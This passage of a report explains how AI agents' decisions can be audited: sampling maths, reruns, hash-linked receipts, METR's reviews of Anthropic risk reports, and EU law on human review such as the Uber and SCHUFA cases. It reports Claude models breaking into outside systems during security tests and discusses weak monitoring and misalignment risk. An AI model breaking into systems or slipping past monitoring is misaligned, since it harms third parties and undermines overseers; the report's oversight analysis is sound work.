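| Procedure | In a financial audit | For an AI agent's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Read the contract behind a recorded sale | Read the page the agent relied on |
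| Confirmation | Ask the bank for the balance, and have it reply directly to the auditor | Ask the weather service what wind speed it recorded |
| Reperformance | Repeat a check that the company's staff say they did | Run the agent's tests or calculations again |

The standard treats evidence from a knowledgeable outside source as more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside the company, and original documents as more reliable than copies. By that measure, an agent's own summary of its work is weak evidence.

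In the insurance example, the AI system relied on a surveyor's letter about rotten rafters in a different house. The letter was genuine, so inspecting it would not have exposed the mistake, but phoning the surveyor, who knew which house it described, probably would have.

### Sixty clean decisions

Nobody can phone a surveyor about every claim, so auditors test a sample. Suppose an auditor picks 60 of an agent's decisions at random, checks each one thoroughly and finds no errors. If 5% of all the agent's decisions were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be

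0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. For other sample sizes with no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of decisions checked. One error among the 60 decisions would raise the limit to about 7.7%.

This assumes that the auditor recognises every error they see. An auditor who notices half of the errors can rule out only error rates above about 10%.

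Rare, severe errors are a bigger problem because a sample will usually miss them. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions and one of them deletes the customer database, a sample of 60 has a 0.6% chance of including it. The auditor would probably report that fewer than 5% of the decisions were wrong, which would be true but would not reveal the deletion. To rule out an error rate of one in 10,000, the auditor would need to check about 30,000 decisions and find no errors.

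Financial auditors face this problem too. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, they should individually examine any item they should not risk missing in a sample, such as a very large payment. A company could likewise review every deletion and payment its agents make and every message they send to outsiders. But it would have to know in advance which actions are dangerous, and some look ordinary, as with the file called report.csv that contained raw invoices.

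A random sample of transcripts can easily miss rare incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. If each incident was in one transcript, a random sample of 60 would have had about one chance in 800 of including any of them. For a 95% chance of including at least one, Anthropic would have had to read about 89,000 transcripts.

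Even the full search missed an incident, because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. No sample of the 141,000 could have found it either. Auditors call this a completeness problem and test for it separately, for instance by starting from delivery notes and checking that each has an entry in the books. Anthropic found the missing transcripts while gathering material for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

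Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, although Claude was reviewing Claude's own behavior, as it does in auto mode.

### Replaying a record and running the agent again

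Going through the stored record (a stored replay) and running the agent again (a rerun) can give different answers.

Take the agent that proposed deleting the folder "archive" because a three-year-old note said there was a backup, and suppose that the developer approved. A stored replay would show the auditor the note, its date and the command. A rerun would start on a computer that no longer has the folder. Even if someone restored it, the agent might act differently, for several reasons:

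- The web pages, search results and files it reads may have changed.
- Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and one different choice early on can change everything the agent sees afterwards.
- The company that supplies the model may have updated it.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) adds that the instructions, the tools and the surrounding software all change independently. If the agent leaves the folder alone the second time, the record of the first run may still be correct.

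The auditor can still learn things from a rerun that the record can't show. They could restore the folder on a test machine, change the date on the note to last week, and run the agent 20 times with each date. If it deleted the folder about equally often with both dates, the age of the note probably made little difference. The record can show that the agent read the date but not whether the date mattered, because it holds only one run, as Uber's log did after the crash in Tempe.

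A rerun that gives the same result is also weaker evidence of a correct decision than it seems, because an agent that misreads the note the same way every time will pass any consistency test. Seyedkazemi Ardebili cites a study of financial agents that found, over thousands of runs, no detectable link between how consistently agents decided and how accurate they were.

NovaFabric, the recording system that Seyedkazemi Ardebili built, offers a middle option by rerunning the agent's program with the model's stored responses instead of calling the model. The program made no live model calls in any of the ten test scenarios. But only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion, because the system could not yet supply the tools' stored responses. Until it can, an auditor has to be careful where a replay runs, because a program that can still reach live tools could delete the folder again.

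### A receipt for each claim

A long record is of little use if the auditor cannot tell which part of it each statement is based on. For example, an agent's report might put a genuine citation next to a claim the citation was never meant to support. If the auditor checked the citation and the log separately, both would look fine, because the cited passage and the logged steps are real.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) links the pieces with hashes. A hash function turns any text into a short code, here 64 characters long. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

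Once the agent has answered, the software makes a receipt for each claim in the answer:

1. It hashes the whole list of recorded steps, in order, up to and including the answer.
2. It notes exactly where the claim appears in those steps, down to the first and last character, and hashes the claim.
3. It notes the source document, the position of the passage and the exact quotation, and hashes the passage.
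4. It notes which version of the document the agent received and whether the agent had permission to read it.
5. It joins all of this together and hashes the result.

If H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by", the final code is roughly

H(steps ‖ claim ‖ position of the claim ‖ sources ‖ versions and permissions).

To check a receipt, the auditor's software recomputes every code from the stored record. If someone has attached the receipt to another claim, replaced the document with a later version or changed the order of the steps, the codes no longer match.

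Hu and colleagues tested this with 1,280 substitutions, each swapping a claim, source, version or run for another. The receipts exposed 1,275 of them and wrongly rejected about 0.3% of genuine records. When the researchers moved evidence to a different claim, a citation with a separate log revealed the swap 18% of the time. Adding a shared run number to both raised this to 23%, and the full receipt raised it to 99%.

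Checking a stored record took about a thousandth of a second, while rerunning the agent took 17 seconds. In tests with a real language model, more than 99.7% of the records passed both the stored replay and the rerun. But the researchers kept the model, tools and documents unchanged, so a rerun on the open web would match much less often.

### Intact evidence that proves nothing

A receipt shows where a claim came from, but not whether the source supports the claim. Hu and colleagues altered each of 16 valid receipts in ten ways. Nine kinds of alteration damaged the record, for example by changing a quotation or moving a step, and the software rejected all 144 damaged receipts. The tenth left the record intact but changed the claim so that the passage no longer supported it, and the software accepted all 16 receipts altered this way.

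They passed because the test of support accepted any claim if at least half of its distinct words appeared in the passage. For example, if the passage reads "The surveyor found no rot in the rafters of number 41", the claim "The surveyor found rot in the rafters of number 41" passes because all of its words are in the passage, even though it contradicts the passage.

Hu and colleagues designed the 16 claims to expose this weakness, and they also tried better tests. One uses fixed rules to check for contradictions and to confirm that every number and name in the claim appears in the passage. Another uses a language model as a judge. The table gives the results, measured against human judgements, for kinds of mistake that the researchers had not used to set up the tests.

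| Test of support | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 34.9% | 14.1% |
| Language model as judge | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| Fixed rules | 9.4% | 16.2% |

The better tests remove most false approvals but still reject about one good claim in seven. They could help an auditor choose which claims to read first, but an organisation that let one block claims automatically would lose a lot of sound work.

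Even a perfect test of support would compare the claim only with the passage the agent cited. The insurance system's recommendation would get a valid receipt because the surveyor's letter is genuine, but the receipt would not include the correction on page 655. The recorded steps are more helpful because they list the pages the system opened. An auditor who sees that it never opened page 655 at least knows to check that page.

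### Trusting the recorder

Hu and colleagues assume that the program that runs the agent and writes its log is honest. The software computes the hashes after the agent has answered, so they can reveal only later changes. If the program logged a wind speed that the weather database never returned, the hash would match the false figure. A company that stores both the record and the hashes could also rewrite the record and compute new hashes undetected, unless someone outside the company had kept the old ones.

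NovaFabric deals with the second problem by signing each record, getting it timestamped by an outside authority and storing it in a log that allows only additions. It rejected all three kinds of tampering in its tests. Its design lets an outsider check a record without installing NovaFabric, although no independent party has tried this yet. The first problem remains, because whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check would reveal it.

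An accurate record can also have gaps. In tests, NovaFabric captured every model call and every expected call made through a common standard for connecting tools, but on average it captured only 65% of the kinds of evidence that the test scenarios called for. It is also designed to drop events when its local storage is full, rather than slow the agent down. That is a sensible choice, but an auditor who finds no email in the record cannot conclude that the agent sent none. NovaFabric reports how complete each record is, which should at least discourage that mistake.

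Financial auditors can check an untrustworthy bookkeeper's records by writing to the bank. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes a similar method, *Notarized Agents*, in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it. If the weather database signed its replies, the insurance clerk could check the wind speed without trusting the insurer's log. The signature would prove only that the database had returned that figure, so it wouldn't reveal a broken wind gauge. The method also depends on outside services agreeing to sign.

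### From a conclusion back to its evidence

An auditor with a complete and accurate record may still have thousands of steps to read. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) reorganises the record as a graph, so that the auditor can start from a conclusion and follow links back to the evidence for it.

The bottom layer is a direct copy of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The next layer groups these into steps, such as a command and its result, and the top layer groups the steps into phases, such as inspecting the data or testing the code. Labelled links connect the items. For example, a command "produces" a table, the table "supports" a claim, and a test run "checks" a change. Reviewers can start with the claims that aren't linked to any check.

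In one of the paper's two examples, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handle a point missing from the network, added a safeguard and wrote another test. Its final message reported one passing test run. The graph separated the two stages, so a reviewer could see which test covered which behaviour.

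But only the bottom layer is a plain record. A language model decides which steps belong together and what supports what. A false "supports" link looks the same as a true one until somebody opens the records underneath. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model can be wrong or give unstable results, and recommend treating the graph as an aid to auditing, not as a source of truth.

The paper reports no experiment with users, so nobody yet knows whether the graph helps people catch mistakes. Links labelled "supports" could make people overconfident, as the green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin's study may have done. A fair test would give one group the graph and another the plain record, include some wrong links, and count the errors people missed and the sound work they rejected.

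### How much an outside auditor gets to see

All these tools help only people who are allowed to open the record. AI companies' records contain trade secrets, so an outside auditor often depends on what the company agrees to share. In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's reviews of those reports show how much the terms of access can vary.

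For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Three later reviews had different terms.

| Published in 2026 | What METR used | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | The report, further non-public material and its own tests | The risk was very low, but the report did not show it |
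| 20 October | Anthropic's internal report only | The risk was probably low, but the report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| 5 November | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data | The risk was low, but the models may have passed an early-warning threshold |

The May review concerned the risk that a model could automate research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had judged by the report's evidence alone. It agreed because it could check the conclusion independently, using evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model.

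The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the risk of harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. It was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do much harm, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

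The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) left out some examples that METR had read. Those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring, and could correct that view only by taking METR's word. METR, in turn, had to take Anthropic's word for everything the internal report left out. The public report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is hardly an outside opinion because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

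Companies have a serious argument against publishing some evidence. A detailed account of how a company uses AI to speed up its research could help its competitors do the same, and so increase the risk that the audit is meant to measure. This argument doesn't apply to showing the evidence to an auditor who has promised to keep it confidential. That has other risks, because each extra person with access could leak secrets, and an evaluator who works inside a company and depends on its goodwill may become reluctant to criticise it.

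Anthropic has since given METR much more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risk, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

The company can still remove confidential details. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR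 was free to state its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

People who read a company's audited accounts rely on the auditor's opinion without seeing the invoices. But auditors must follow published standards and can lose their licence, and PCAOB inspectors can open the audit files and check the work. AI evaluation has nothing so well established. A second evaluator with the same access could do part of the inspectors' job without making any secrets public. That would be especially useful for the November assessment, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

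## European law on meaningful human review

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a person whose loan application was refused by a computer can often demand that a human reconsider the decision, and can ask how the computer reached it. Readers of METR's reviews, by contrast, have no right to see what Anthropic redacted.

The basic rule is in Article 22 of the GDPR. According to the legal website Verfassungsblog (2023), it applies when a decision is made about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal effects or affects the person significantly. Article 22 forbids such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still insist on human intervention, give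 their side and contest the decision.

Under European data protection regulators' guidelines, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a human merely rubber-stamps it. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the guidelines as requiring that the human's involvement be more than symbolic and that the human have the authority and competence to change the decision. So if the insurance clerk clicks "reject" whenever the AI system recommends it, the company cannot claim that a human decided.

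### A score that counted as a decision

Sometimes the person making a decision works for one company and the computer is run by another. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a lender refused a loan to a person identified in court as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA about the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision to refuse the loan.

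The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. The bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen, and SCHUFA could explain it but would otherwise have had no duty to do so.

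If courts apply the same reasoning to reviewers within one company, they could find it hard to tell careful reviewers from careless ones when the system is very accurate. Suppose a system is right in 98 cases out of 100. A careful reviewer who catches both mistakes agrees with it 98% of the time, and a careless one who approves everything agrees 100% of the time. A lower agreement rate would not prove much either, because the company could tell its staff to reject cases at random. Courts therefore need better evidence of a real review than the agreement rate.

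### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

Four drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the procedure. Software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team made the final decision. They were supposed to consider facts besides the software's findings. Both had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

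In 2021 the district court accepted that the procedure Uber described was meaningful human review. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that the drivers had not contested Uber's description, and Dutch civil courts treat an uncontested statement as proven. The court therefore never tested whether the reviewers followed the procedure.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers, finding that Uber had not shown that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act", as the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023) reports. The reviewers worked in Krakow, nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear, according to a post in the AI Incident Database. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases where the team had talked to a driver before deciding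 whether to close the account permanently.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver first. An interview proves only that a human took part, so the court did not demand much. But an interview can produce evidence that the software lacks. A driver accused of making a needless detour might mention a closed road, and the reviewer could then check whether it was closed.

Uber could not show how carefully its reviewers had worked. That was enough for the appeal court, so it did not need to decide how careful they had been. A company that relies on human review should therefore record what its reviewers looked at, whom they spoke to and how often they disagreed with the software.

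In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for other automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. CNIL, the French regulator, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these included temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these cases. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations and will appeal. Uber also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

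Article 22 is harder to apply to smaller, faster decisions. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective action described by Rechtspraak, a foundation argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver gets it. A person could hardly review each choice while the passenger waited. If the foundation wins, Uber would probably have to fit these decisions into one of the exceptions and offer review afterwards.

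### What explanation a person is owed

According to Metikoš, the appeal court also required Uber to tell the three successful drivers the factors behind its decisions and the general weight of each, in enough detail for them to understand the reasons. Uber argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets, but the court held that this did not justify withholding everything.

In February 2025 the CJEU clarified what an explanation of an automated decision must contain, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result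 might be. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

Suppose the agency tells the customer that she would have got the contract with two fewer missed payments. If she has never missed a payment, she knows at once that her record is wrong, which she might not discover from a formula with 200 weights. The word "actually" requires what this report calls a faithful explanation. Such an explanation is easier to give for missed payments than for a pattern that nobody can name, like the signal of race in X-rays.

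The Amsterdam court granted the right to an explanation only for solely automated decisions, so a person whose case gets a genuine human review can lose that right. This happened to the driver whom Uber had interviewed. Metikoš criticises this narrow reading and prefers a 2020 ruling by the Austrian regulator, which ordered an explanation for a decision that was not solely automated.

### What overseers must be able to do

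The GDPR applies to decisions about people, while Article 14 of the AI Act covers the design of high-risk AI systems. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers to build these systems so that overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
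- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but overseers who are aware of the bias can still give in to it. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or require them to perceive the system's evidence. A mammography AI could meet all five of the article's requirements while reacting to a pattern that no radiologist can see.

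A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate.

Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both to agree lets through only 4% of the false matches but rejects 19% of the true ones. If both look at the same blurred photograph, their mistakes will not be independent, and the second person will add less protection. Uber also required two reviewers to agree, but the appeal court still ruled against its procedure.

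High-risk systems must also automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match. The AI Act does not list what the log must contain for other high-risk systems, so a log might comply without storing the input that decided a case. Developers and users must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. By comparison, the Uber drivers waited two years between their first ruling and the appeal.

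### What applies in December 2026

Most of these AI Act duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on solely automated decisions, and the right to information about them | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act duty to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, reworded in July 2026 |
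| AI Act oversight and logging for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act oversight and logging for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duty to support staff's understanding of AI is weaker than it was. Under the new text, organisations must take measures to support this understanding but need not guarantee any specific level of it.

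Systems on the market before the postponed dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

For most of the listed uses, the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision. This fills part of the gap that Metikoš criticised. The right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet.

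Even after the AI Act fully applies, Article 14 will not directly cover many of the systems in this report. The Act excludes military systems, and driverless cars come mainly under separate vehicle legislation. Ordinary coding agents are not on the list of high-risk uses. Handling the clerk's roof claim is not on it either, because the entry on insurance covers only life and health policies. The GDPR may still protect the homeowner if losing the claim affects them significantly.

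### Whether people can do what the law requires

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents, and found two flaws. Most research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies require, and the policies make bad algorithms look acceptable. An agency can buy a faulty system, assign a junior employee to oversee it and blame that person when something goes wrong.

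Green would let governments use algorithms, but an agency would first have to justify the use in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. An agency should not use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even with human oversight.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reached similar conclusions. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists mistaken assumptions about oversight and gives examples:

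- That overseers can override the system. Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories. Advisers could change the category, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes.
- That overseers want to prevent harm. Australian officials were supposed to check debt notices produced by the Robodebt system, but their targets rewarded the number of notices issued.
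- That oversight can make up for a bad system. The makers of IBM's Watson for Oncology relied on doctors to catch unsafe treatment advice, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it.

The EDPS also describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow a fair AI's recommendations than an unfair one's. They tended to put their company's interests first, and more evidence would not have helped any who did not want to use it.

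Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS suggests treating the system as if it decided alone. The paper offers no legal interpretation, but its suggestion is close to the reasoning in SCHUFA. The EDPS also recommends regular outside audits and describes airport software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. This measures how often screeners catch threats, which Article 14 does not require.

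The first flaw Green describes doesn't seem to apply to all oversight. The Aberdeen reviewers, who had earlier mammograms for comparison, found extra cancers. But the evidence on approval prompts supports Green's claim when overseers are hurried or have little to compare the answer with.

The best defence of human review is that someone should have to answer for a decision that takes away a person's income, and that the person affected should be able to put their case to someone who can change the decision. This defence holds even if reviewers catch few errors. Green accepts that government decisions should respond to individual circumstances, which fixed rules can miss.

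The argument about responsibility is the weaker of the two. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns that companies can use overseers as scapegoats. It makes more sense to hold the company that chose the system responsible, and the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber rather than its staff.

The argument about appeals is stronger, because a reviewer who hears an appeal learns something new from the person affected. But appeals mostly correct decisions that went against someone, such as Uber wrongly deactivating a driver. If a reviewer wrongly clears a dangerous driver, that driver has no reason to appeal. Appeals therefore cannot replace the testing that Green wants before an agency adopts a system.

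### A bus driver and a loose sensor

Suppose a bus company uses an AI system to monitor its employees' driving. A sensor in each bus measures motion along three axes 100 times a second, producing 162 million numbers in 150 hours of driving. The system recommends dismissing one driver for 47 episodes of dangerous braking. The manager who must approve the dismissal sees the number of episodes and a jagged graph. But a mechanic refitted the sensor badly, so it records speed bumps as hard braking.

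If the manager simply signs the dismissal, the decision is solely automated under Article 22. The company would struggle to show that it needed to dismiss people this way under their contracts, and an employee's consent is rarely freely given. The company therefore needs a meaningful review, even though nobody can judge the driving by looking at the readings.

The law probably doesn't require the manager to learn to read them, but it does require someone who can refuse the dismissal and has good grounds for deciding. The manager could compare the 47 episodes with the bus's video, or check whether other drivers seem to brake just as hard in the same bus. The manager should also hear the driver, who may remember that the trouble began the day after a repair.

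If the review is inadequate and the decision still counts as solely automated, the driver is also entitled to an explanation. Telling the driver that fewer than 20 episodes would not have led to this recommendation might satisfy the CJEU, but it would not reveal the loose sensor, whereas a list of the dates and buses might. The company should keep that list, the video and a note of what the manager checked.

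From 2 December 2027, Article 14 would also require the developer to make the system's limits clear, including any difficulty in telling braking from bumps. The company would have to appoint a trained overseer and keep the logs. But these duties will not apply if the system was on the market before that date and its design does not change significantly. In that case, the driver will have to rely on the GDPR and ordinary employment law.

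The manager may find no video and no other driver who has used the bus. Dismissing the driver would then mean trusting the sensor without checking it, but ignoring a correct warning could put passengers at risk. The company could fit a second sensor and have an instructor ride along for a few days before deciding.
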